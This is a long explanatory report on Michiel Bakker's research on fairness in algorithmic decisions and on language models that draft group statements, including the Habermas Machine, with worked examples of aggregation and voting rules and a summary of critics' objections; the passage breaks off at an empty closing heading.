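# Michiel Bakker on consensus-finding language models and collective alignment

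## Michiel Bakker's career and the background to the work

Michiel Bakker is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how artificial intelligence can help people who disagree find a position they share. He is best known for work on using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft a single text from several people's written opinions that all of them might endorse. He and his co-authors, many of them at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published a first model of this kind in 2022 and a larger system, the Habermas Machine, in the journal *Science* in 2024. Michael Henry Tessler is the first author of the *Science* paper, and Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick are co-authors of both papers.

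The work lies between AI alignment and deliberative democracy. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, which becomes harder when people want different things. Deliberative democracy is the theory that collective decisions get their legitimacy from reasoned discussion among citizens, not from counting votes alone.

### From quantum physics to computer science

Bakker came to both fields from physics. He is from Amsterdam, earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Delft University of Technology, and worked on quantum computing at IBM and at QuTech, a research institute in Delft, according to *Michiel Bakker*, an MIT Media Lab profile from his student years. The publication list on his homepage, *Michiel Bakker*, starts in 2013 with a paper on particle and photon detectors. It also includes a 2019 *Nature* paper on imaging a cluster of 27 nuclear spins with a quantum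 sensor, published after he had changed subject. Between Delft and MIT, he co-founded Bloomon, an online flower company, in London.

At MIT he joined the Media Lab's Human Dynamics group, where Alex "Sandy" Pentland supervised his doctorate in computer science. His papers with the group and its collaborators include work on measuring the integration of Syrian refugees in Turkey from mobile phone records, using machine learning to recommend charts for a dataset, and estimating where SARS-CoV-2 spread in large cities. His thesis, dated September 2020, is about how to make automated decisions fair when information about people costs money.

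### Fairness and the price of information

A statistical model that helps to grant loans or diagnose disease can make more mistakes about one group of people than another, for instance because the data describe one group poorly. An existing remedy was to randomise some of the finished model's decisions until the error rates matched. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, started from the drawbacks of that remedy. Randomising wastes information the decision-maker already has. It is also unfair within a group, because two people with identical records can receive different decisions by chance.

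Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2019) looked instead at how much a decision-maker finds out about each person before deciding. In *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making*, the decision-maker acquires facts about a person one at a time, at a cost, and stops once they know enough by some criterion. The paper gives a framework for choosing the stopping criteria so that one type of error is equally common in different groups.

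In a hypothetical case, a doctor tests patients from groups A and B for a disease that half of each group has. If everyone gets one test, the doctor is wrong about 10% of group A and 25% of group B. To equalise these error rates by randomising, the doctor would have to reverse almost a fifth of the decisions about group A, chosen at random, which would raise that group's error rate to 25%.

Suppose the doctor keeps testing until 90% sure either way. One test is enough for group A. In group B, a first positive result only brings the probability of disease to 75%, so the doctor orders another test. Once positive results outnumber negative ones by two, the odds of disease are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%, and the doctor stops. The same holds in reverse for negative results. Now 10% of decisions are wrong in both groups, and nobody in group A is worse off than before. The burden falls on group B, whose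 members need 3.2 tests each on average, assuming the tests are independent.

Equal confidence does not always give equal error rates, though. If the disease affects 50% of one group and 30% of another, and the doctor stops testing at exactly a 90% or 10% probability of disease in both, the doctor will miss 10% of the sick people in the first group and 25% in the second. Three-quarters of patients in the second group end at a 10% probability of disease. One in ten of them is sick, which is 7.5% of the group and a quarter of its sick people. The doctor can reduce the 25% to 10% by clearing patients in the second group only when their probability of disease falls to about 4%. But the doctor will then still wrongly diagnose about 10% of the healthy people in the first group and 4% in the second. The 2019 framework also equalises only one type of error, and any method of this kind requires that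 further tests exist and that someone pays for them.

In the doctoral thesis *Improving fairness in budget-constrained algorithmic decision-making*, Bakker (2020) proposed three methods for this setting, with guarantees for a subgroup or for an individual. In the second part of the thesis, Bakker found bias in statistical models already used to help distribute social programmes among millions of households in the developing world, and proposed a decision-support tool to address it. In *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) extended this fairness work with confidence thresholds, the kind of cut-off the doctor uses above.

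Bakker and co-authors returned to the idea in later research on group discussion. Citing the 2019 paper, they suggested that an AI mediator could ask a participant for more information whenever its prediction of that person's preferences was too uncertain.

### Google DeepMind and the MIT faculty

After his doctorate, Bakker moved to Google DeepMind, and his research shifted from decisions about individuals to cooperation within groups. A 2021 paper modelled cooperation in network games. A 2023 paper, with Kevin McKee as first author, used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to support cooperation in groups of people. Bakker also worked on the consensus-finding language models during these years.

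The order of Bakker's posts at DeepMind and MIT is clearer than their dates. *Dr. Michiel Bakker*, an entry on the third-party profile site ScholarLink, dates his start at DeepMind to 2021 and his start at MIT to 2024. Both years are plausible, but neither has stronger support. By November 2024, his faculty page at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, listed him as an assistant professor and as a senior research scientist at DeepMind. According to the current version of the page, *Michiel Anton Bakker*, he holds the Mitsui Career Development chair in Contemporary Technology and is affiliated with MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, its Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, and its Center for Constructive Communication.

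It is unclear whether Bakker still works at DeepMind. The Center for Constructive Communication listed him at both MIT and DeepMind in June 2026, as did MIT Sloan in August 2026. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, December 2025), a policy report, and *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 28 May 2026), a study of AI agents that deliberate for absent users, list only MIT. This is weak evidence that he left DeepMind, because a researcher with two employers may sign a paper under only one of them. University biographies often go out of date, so they are not strong evidence either. None of these sources gives a leaving date, and the two MIT pages make it somewhat more likely than not that he held both posts in mid-2026.

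### Public positions on AI risk

Bakker has put his name to two recent texts about the future of AI as a whole. The earlier is the policy report on Europe, which the research organisation RAND published in December 2025. Negele and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

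Negele and colleagues' main request is for the President of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally finished within six months, and to have it presented to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. It would follow the model of the Draghi Report, the 2024 study of European competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. They consider the new report urgent because Europe is in a weak position. By RAND's figures, Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and its models trail the best by 6 to 12 months. The EU's AI Office has €46 million in funding, compared with £100 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Bakker is the ninth of eleven authors, so their report is better evidence of what he is willing to endorse than of what he wrote.

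The second text, "We Must Act Now", is much shorter, at 88 words, and came out on 13 July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organisers and counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories. MIT Sloan, summarising a *New York Times* article, reports fifteen laureates and nearly 200 signatories in all, and lists Bakker as one of nine from the school.

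The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They consider both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards possible, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing humans, as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They propose no particular law, tax or limit on AI development, which probably helps explain why so many people could sign. Korinek told *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that it is "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

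Both texts are requests to prepare for AI that may soon be far more capable. Bakker's own research is on a narrower subject, using language models to help a group of people settle on a text.

### Language models, human ratings and deliberation

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) is to follow a given text. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good summaries, which makes similar output more likely.

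Examples of good writing are not enough to settle which of two passable answers people like better, so developers also collect human ratings. They show people several outputs and ask for a score or a choice. Since people cannot rate everything a model might write, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In a common version the reward model gives each text a number *r*, and the predicted probability that someone prefers text A to text B is

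1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points for text A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of many drafts, or to retrain the language model by reinforcement learning so that it produces high-scoring text more often. Either way, the reward model's mistakes carry over. If raters tended to favour long or flattering answers, the final system will probably favour them too.

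An ordinary reward model also pools its raters' scores, which matters a good deal for Bakker's work. Suppose four people rate two texts from 1 to 7. The first text gets 7, 7, 1 and 1, and the second gets four 4s. Both average 4, although only the first split the group. A personal reward model preserves this information by predicting how much each person will agree with a text, given that person's written opinion. This leaves open how to combine the predictions for a whole group.

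A citizens' assembly is a representative sample of the public that meets to reason through a contentious issue and make recommendations. Low and colleagues note that people often regard these recommendations as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures. But assemblies are expensive and slow to convene, and only a small part of the population can take part at any one time.

A mediator is a neutral person who helps people in a dispute look for something they can all accept. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI does part of that job by collecting each person's views privately and proposing a shared text. In this report, a group statement is a shared text meant to win the approval of every member of a particular group. The aim is common ground, meaning what the members accept as a shared basis for further discussion or decision, whether or not they agree on everything. Human mediators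 also manage the conversation, for example by making sure that everyone gets time to speak, but Bakker's systems leave that to other people or tools. Participants must also still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, as Low and colleagues point out.

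## Agreement as an alignment target and the 2022 consensus model

Alignment research often assumes a single user, real or typical, but Bakker starts with a group whose members disagree. Kellogg School of Management's *The Habermas Machine* (2025), the abstract of a talk he gave in June 2025, describes the aim as AI that respects diverse values "rather than imposing a singular perspective". Igoe's *The Perils and Possibilities of AI* quotes him at an MIT reunion the same year on governance systems that would ensure AI "does what we collectively want".

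The case behind these remarks goes back to 2022, when Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write group statements. Bakker, Martin Chadwick and Hannah Sheahan contributed equally to the work. Their argument has five steps:

1. People's values differ, so on many questions no single answer suits everyone.
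2. Standard training pools many people's ratings and so treats them as one generic user.
3. A model can predict which texts a person will approve of from what that person has written about the question.
4. Developers can combine these predictions into one score for a whole group.
5. Developers can therefore train a model to serve a group whose members disagree.

### Disagreement and the generic user

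The 2022 experiments give some idea of how much people disagree. Before writing anything, participants rated a position statement, the question rephrased as a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". Only about 5% of ratings were neutral. Groups had members on both sides in 50.6% of rounds on topics similar to those used in training, and in 37.1% of rounds on new topics. The participants were all UK users of a crowdsourcing site, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, so a whole country probably disagrees more deeply.

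Some disagreement is also noise. Participants rated every text twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of them because their two sets of ratings did not match well enough. Bakker co-wrote a paper on this problem, and its emphasis changed between versions. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objected first to the "flawed assumption" that human preferences are homogeneous. The abstract of the published version, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), focuses instead on errors and careless answers. A model that treats every disagreement as a difference in values will also learn from carelessness. Keeping only consistent raters, as in 2022, is a reasonable remedy, although it may also remove people who are really undecided.

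The claim about a generic user needs qualification. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a common type of reward model, when trained on many people's choices, in effect ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter prefers it to another option. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two people rank B over C over A. A majority likes A best, but B wins by 7 points to 6.

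Pooled training therefore does reflect disagreement, but through a voting rule that nobody chose, applied to whichever raters the developer hired. Everyone gets the same result. This complaint is milder than the one Bakker and his co-authors made, but it is enough to support their argument, because a particular group still has no say in what the model treats as a good answer.

### How the model works

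The researchers needed questions on which reasonable people differ. They wrote 152 by hand, such as "Should we support water privatization?", and had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, generate 3,500 more in the same style. They checked these one by one and kept 2,922. They reserved 302 of those, on separate topics, to test how the model performed on new subjects.

The 3,211 participants were split into 746 groups of four or five. In each round, they had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model received the question and the opinions and wrote candidate group statements. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality of writing.

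The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla, the model that writes the statements, on statements with high quality ratings. They included these whatever position they took, so that the model would keep producing a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train the personal reward model, a separate copy of Chinchilla with an extra layer that outputs a number. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement. They trained it to predict which of two candidates that person had rated higher, using 10,434 such pairs for the final version. The researchers went through the cycle twice.

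In the finished system, the writing model produces 16 candidates for a group of five, and the reward model scores each candidate for each person, giving 80 scores. An aggregation rule combines each candidate's five scores into one, and the group sees the highest-scoring candidate. Because the system applies the rule only at this last stage, an operator can change it without retraining anything.

### Combining the scores

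The aggregation rule in the 2022 model is a social welfare function, a tool economists use to turn numerical measures of individual welfare into one measure for a group. Bakker and colleagues took theirs from a standard family. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted scores of *n* people, the group's welfare is

W_α = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

W₁ = (*u*₁ × … × *u*ₙ)^(1/*n*), for α = 1.

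The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which the researchers call Utilitarian. At α = 1 it ranks candidates by the product of their scores. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. They call this Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off person.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that, for a group of three, the reward model predicts scores of 7, 7 and 1 for statement A and 5, 4 and 4 for statement B.

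| Rule | A (7, 7, 1) | B (5, 4, 4) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5 | 4.33 | A |
| Product (α = 1) | 49 | 80 | B |
| Minimum (α = ∞) | 1 | 4 | B |

Two people love statement A and one strongly rejects it, while nobody objects much to statement B. The choice changes from A to B as α rises past about 0.56. The mathematics doesn't determine what α should be, so someone has to decide how much extra weight the least satisfied person deserves.

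All three calculations also require that a 4 for one person means the same as a 4 for another. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that such comparisons are possible, and Bakker and colleagues say only that they assume it "for simplicity". Their training method makes the problem worse, because the reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Training therefore penalized errors in the difference between that person's two scores, but not in their overall level. Adding 5 points to every score the model predicted for one person would not have made it do worse in training.

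If it has scored the third person in the example 5 points too low on both statements, the corrected scores are 7, 7 and 6 for statement A, and 5, 4 and 9 for statement B. The average still favours A by the same margin, but the product and the minimum switch from B to A. This kind of error can therefore change the result under the rules meant to protect dissenters, but not under the average. However, people whose scores are more spread out have more influence on the average.

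The researchers checked that their conclusions held when they used medians, and when they used a regression that does not assume equal steps on the rating scale. These checks covered only how they analysed people's ratings afterwards, so they do not show that the predicted scores were comparable when the system combined them. The Habermas Machine later avoided the issue by combining rankings instead of scores.

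### What the tests found

In the main tests, participants preferred the Utilitarian version's statements to those of Chinchilla with only a prompt more than 70% of the time, whether or not the prompt included examples. A much smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, also beat the prompted Chinchilla about 75% of the time after the same kind of training, although it learned from data that the large model had helped produce.

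To measure how much of this improvement came from predicting individual approval, the researchers also tested the fine-tuned writing model alone, having it write one statement instead of using those predictions to select from 16. On familiar topics, fine-tuning accounted for about three-quarters of the gain in agreement over prompting with examples, measured on the scale of their regression, and selection accounted for the rest. On new topics, selection accounted for a little over 40%.

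Selection had a larger effect on unanimity. In rounds where the position statement had divided the group, the full system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the fine-tuned model without selection and 31.6% and 33.8% for the prompted models. Fine-tuning alone did not improve on prompting, so the gain from selection is the study's best evidence that predicting individual approval helps a divided group. Still, prompting alone produced such a statement in about a third of divided rounds, and the full system failed to produce one in most of them.

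In another test, each participant rated the system's statements alongside the opinions of the other group members. The participant's favourite statement beat their favourite human opinion 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% on new ones. But the group members had written their own views rather than looking for a compromise, so the result does not show that the model was better than a person at finding agreement.

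The researchers also secretly left one or two opinions out of some statements. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less, on the seven-point scale, than people whose opinions were included (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' ratings of its quality did not reliably differ. The gap in agreement is good evidence that the system did not simply write pleasant text that would suit anyone, but it does not show whether the writing model or the personal scores caused the gap.

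The model's statements varied in quality. When a group of five discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, the selected statement began "We believe" and then repeated one participant's opinion word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". Another participant, however, had opposed any subsidy.

### Why the welfare function made no difference

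The researchers selected statements using three welfare functions, the average, the product and the minimum, and then calculated all three measures from the ratings people actually gave. No function did best on its own measure, although the worked example above suggests that each should have. The only statistically significant difference was that statements selected using the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected using the minimum.

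Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, so the other rules could add little. In one of their examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. The full system's statement opposed a ban in the home but supported one in public places, and they rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. A statement from the writing model without selection supported a ban where children are present, and the same people rated it 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four rated the full system's statement higher, so any sensible rule would choose it. If the 16 candidates mostly differ in this way, the rules will rarely choose different statements.

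There are other possible causes. The minimum depends on a single prediction, so one mistake by the reward model can decide the result, whereas errors partly cancel out in an average. The reward model's training also did not require it to get the level of each person's scores right, which matters for the minimum and the product but not for the average. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

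The null result doesn't affect most of the argument, because combining predicted approvals did help groups compared with not selecting at all. It does undermine the idea that a community could decide how much weight to give its least satisfied member and then get statements to match. The formula allows that choice, but the study gives no evidence that people would notice which option had been chosen.

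### Later work on predicting individuals

The 2022 model is now mainly of historical interest. Its prompt had room for only a handful of opinions, and the prompted models it outperformed were far weaker than current ones. Personal reward models have outlasted it, and the overview *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes them among the methods for adapting a model to particular users.

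How well models can predict people's ratings is still uncertain. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion and rated an AI summary of other people's opinions on the same question. The scores from a small model trained on these ratings correlated with people's own at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. The best general-purpose model in the comparison reached about 0.20. Training on real ratings helps a lot, but the trained model is still often wrong about what a particular person will think.

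Bakker also co-authored *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a study on predicting people's judgements from descriptions of their values. One language model wrote a short description of the values that might explain some of a person's past ratings, and a second model used this profile to predict how the person would rate something new. For the choice not to get a vaccine, the second model assigned a 92% probability to the answer "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty, and a 94% probability to "immoral" when it stressed the collective good.

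Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each kind of information about a person improved the predictions. On four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings and were usually more informative than demographics such as age and religion. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where people's stated politics already predicted their answers well.

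Unlike the 2022 reward model, a profile can carry over to questions the person has written nothing about. The study also included ratings from the Habermas Machine experiments, the data closest to Bakker's work on group statements, but it had only about 3,100 of them, and the results were too noisy to conclude much from.

People can read and correct a written profile of their values. But the profile is still a guess, and several sets of values may fit the same ratings. People may also not want a computer to infer their values. Sorensen and colleagues raise both problems and suggest that people could write their own profiles, for example with the help of an interview.

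### Approval, truth and the range of views

Even with perfect predictions, a developer would know only what people will approve of, and people can approve of a text that is false or bad for them. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model for factual accuracy. They reviewed its statements by hand and found them broadly accurate, but acknowledged that a group statement could be misleading. There is some evidence that the problem gets worse when a model knows a person's opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief.

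An alternative is to have the AI judge what is good for people. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Bakker co-authored, tested this on 100 invented American voters. A model acting as a delegate predicted how each person would vote on a policy, while one acting as a trustee estimated how each outcome would affect that person in the short and long term and voted for the better one. When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, in line with expert opinion.

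On contested questions, however, the trustees moved towards the model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. For GPT-4o, the share of votes that matched its own default rose from 63% to 83%. The models' defaults also matched expert opinion on every policy where experts agreed, so the apparent gain in wisdom may be the same bias, which happened to be right on those policies. Fulay and colleagues give a good reason to be wary of replacing approval with an AI's judgement, but they do not show that approval is evidence of truth.

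A separate objection is that producing one agreed text is only one way to respect different values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish giving a single broadly acceptable answer from representing the views people hold. They say a system that represents those views can aim to cover their range, follow a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. They add that predicting one individual well does not show that a system represents a population.

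Bakker has worked on the first of these aims in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,208 Americans how well answers from eight language models represented their views on 60 questions. They grouped participants by which opinions they agreed with, and counted a view as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. On gun control, for example, where the researchers found six views, an answer that covered only the most common one, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by 5% would score two out of six.

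A good group statement could do badly on this measure, since it may win approval by leaving out whatever people disagree about. That omission may be acceptable when a group has to adopt a policy, because the group needs a single text. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system must choose an action. Someone who asks a chatbot about gun control does not need a single agreed answer, and would usually be better served by hearing several views.

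Bakker and colleagues warn that people might present a group statement as unanimous when it is not. The statement on smoking ends by saying that smoking "should not be banned in the home", and a reader could not tell that one of the four people wanted it banned there.

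## The Habermas Machine: design, experiments and criticism

In the 2022 experiments, a discussion ended once the group had rated its statements, so participants could not ask for changes to the wording. The Habermas Machine lets them do this. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, by their summary, proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree. Tessler and Bakker contributed equally to the study, which had 5,734 UK participants, including those whose ratings trained the system.

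### From private opinions to a revised statement

Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever speaking to one another. Each round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, as in 2022.
2. The machine drafted several group statements from these opinions, and participants rated and ranked them.
3. The statement with the best combined ranking went back to the group, and each person privately wrote a critique of it.
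4. The machine used the critiques to write revised statements, and participants ranked those too.
5. Participants chose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Professional mediators call this private, one-to-one approach caucus mediation. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

In three cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. People may like a later version simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the revised statements took them into account. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that did, which suggests the content of the critiques mattered.

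### The simulated election

The machine chooses each statement it shows the group by simulating an election among the members. As in 2022, a fine-tuned Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements, and a personal reward model predicts how each member would judge them. The machine now converts these predictions into rankings, and in the second round the reward model also takes each member's critique as input. The Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

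A language model that writes 16 drafts often produces several that are nearly the same, and these could split the vote under a simpler rule. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 are near-identical statements, B is a different one, and five people rank them as follows.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A2 | A3 | B |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | A3 | B |
| 3 | A3 | A1 | A2 | B |
| 4 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |
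| 5 | B | A2 | A1 | A3 |

If only first choices counted, B would win with two votes, although three of the five people rank it last. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. Each version of A beats B by 3 to 2. A1 also beats A2 by 3 to 2 and A3 by 4 to 1, so A1 wins. A1 would still beat B by 3 to 2 if the machine had not written A2 and A3.

Sometimes majority preferences form a circle, with A1 beating A2, A2 beating A3, and A3 beating A1. The Schulze method then compares chains of head-to-head wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. One statement finishes ahead of another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than any chain back. A circle among the versions of A would not help B finish ahead of any of them, because B beats none of them and so has no chain to them.

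Rankings ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose the first three people scored A 7 and B 5, while the other two scored A 1 and B 7. All three rules from the 2022 study (average, product and minimum) would choose B, but the Schulze method would still choose A. Any extra protection for a minority must therefore come from the drafts and the critiques.

In a 2025 essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and other members of the team report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Their small reward model also outperformed a much larger general-purpose model without special training for the task.

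### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging about 126 words compared with 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for it. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The "perceived fairness"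 that Tessler and colleagues list among the machine's advantages therefore looks overstated.

The machine's 12-point lead over amateurs is weak evidence of how it would compare with a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their mediators were "nonprofessional", and argue that the machine is valuable mainly for its speed, fairness and potential to work with large groups. It writes a statement in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. This is a good argument for using it with a group of a thousand, but a group of five can easily wait a few minutes.

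### Changes of opinion

Participants rated the position statement before and after the discussions. The researchers measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Across three cohorts with 1,692 participants, group agreement rose by about eight points on average. For groups of five, this is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

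The researchers also had 372 people rate one another's written opinions without seeing a group statement. Group agreement did not change. This is good evidence that reading other people's views is not enough to change it, but these participants did not talk to each other and also skipped the critique stage.

An exploratory result suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI. Opinions converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement won. Tessler and colleagues infer that caucus mediation itself may bring people together, whoever writes the statement. The evidence is thin because participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement. Still, the study does not show that convergence required an AI.

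### Majorities and minorities

A mediator could win approval by siding with the majority. To check for this, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers, which let them place each opinion and group statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement.

Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the text modestly towards the minority. If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revision at 0.28. The measure is rough, however, because people's positions on the line correlated with their own ratings at only 0.64.

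Although the text moved towards the minority, people on balance moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would tend to shrink the majority, because it has more members to lose. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when they saw more statements on its side. This is some evidence against an effect of repetition, but people may still have deferred to the larger side.

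The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. The researchers found some evidence of a shared shift in views on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, and views on Brexit did not change.

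Bias in the language model could produce shifts like these. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no reliable link. This makes bias less likely but does not rule it out. The assembly had no comparison group discussing the same questions without the machine, so its results cannot show how much the machine contributed.

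### Common ground, consensus and Habermas

The 2022 paper called its texts consensus statements, but Tessler and colleagues say the Habermas Machine looks for common ground. Suppose a group accepts this text: "Most of us would lower the voting age, some of us think 16 is too young, and all of us want better teaching about politics." The members have common ground for their next discussion, but no consensus on the voting age. Tessler and colleagues say people may endorse a statement like this because it is a fair outcome, even if it does not match their own view.

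The Habermas Machine may well help groups find common ground, but it was trained and tested on something closer to ordinary agreement. Participants answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?", and the reward model learned to predict their agreement. The convergence results are also about which side people took.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that agreement is the wrong target and that the machine misrepresents Habermas. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to argue in public and be open to agreement, but did not require them to reach it, and any result had to remain open to challenge. The machine instead has people write in private, and its success depends on the text they approve at the end.

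This is a fair criticism of the name, since the machine omits the public argument that Habermas considered essential. But Palomo Hernández goes too far in saying that the design rules out ending without agreement. Participants could reject every statement, and most groups were still not unanimous afterwards. In a third of rounds, people said that their original opinion expressed their current view better than the final group statement did.

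Palomo Hernández also objects that participants had no control over the agenda, because an AI drafted the questions and the designers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. He accepts that this was a feature of the experiments and that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

### Deliberation without conversation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that the procedure is deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), he compares it to people sitting in separate pods and talking only to a machine. He argues that friction between people helps them understand one another's values, and the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other.

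Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors reply in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* that privacy protects people from social pressure. In surveys, participants liked the process, usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, and often reported learning about other views. These results don't show how participants came to see one another, which was Sætra's question. The team accepts that the procedure may lose trust and empathy, which could make an agreement harder to put into practice.

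Bakker has since co-authored an experiment in which people do talk to each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text chat in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

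The researchers scored the discussions on an index of how much participants gave reasons, showed respect and tried to find agreement. Of the groups that had used the chatbot, 61.8% scored above the median control group, while reflecting alone had no detectable effect. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so the scores may have been biased towards the kind of reasoning the chatbot had encouraged. Checks against a second model and human raters reduce this concern.

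Li and colleagues also found that people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than those who had reflected alone, by 0.15 standard deviations. A gap of that size remained after the discussion, by which time most other differences between the conditions had disappeared.

Discussion in the control groups, which had no help from an AI, narrowed the distance between the most extreme opinions by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The reduction was 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, although the difference between the two may be due to chance. Ordinary conversation can evidently bring people closer together, and Tessler and colleagues did not compare the Habermas Machine with it.

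### Facts, stakes and insincere input

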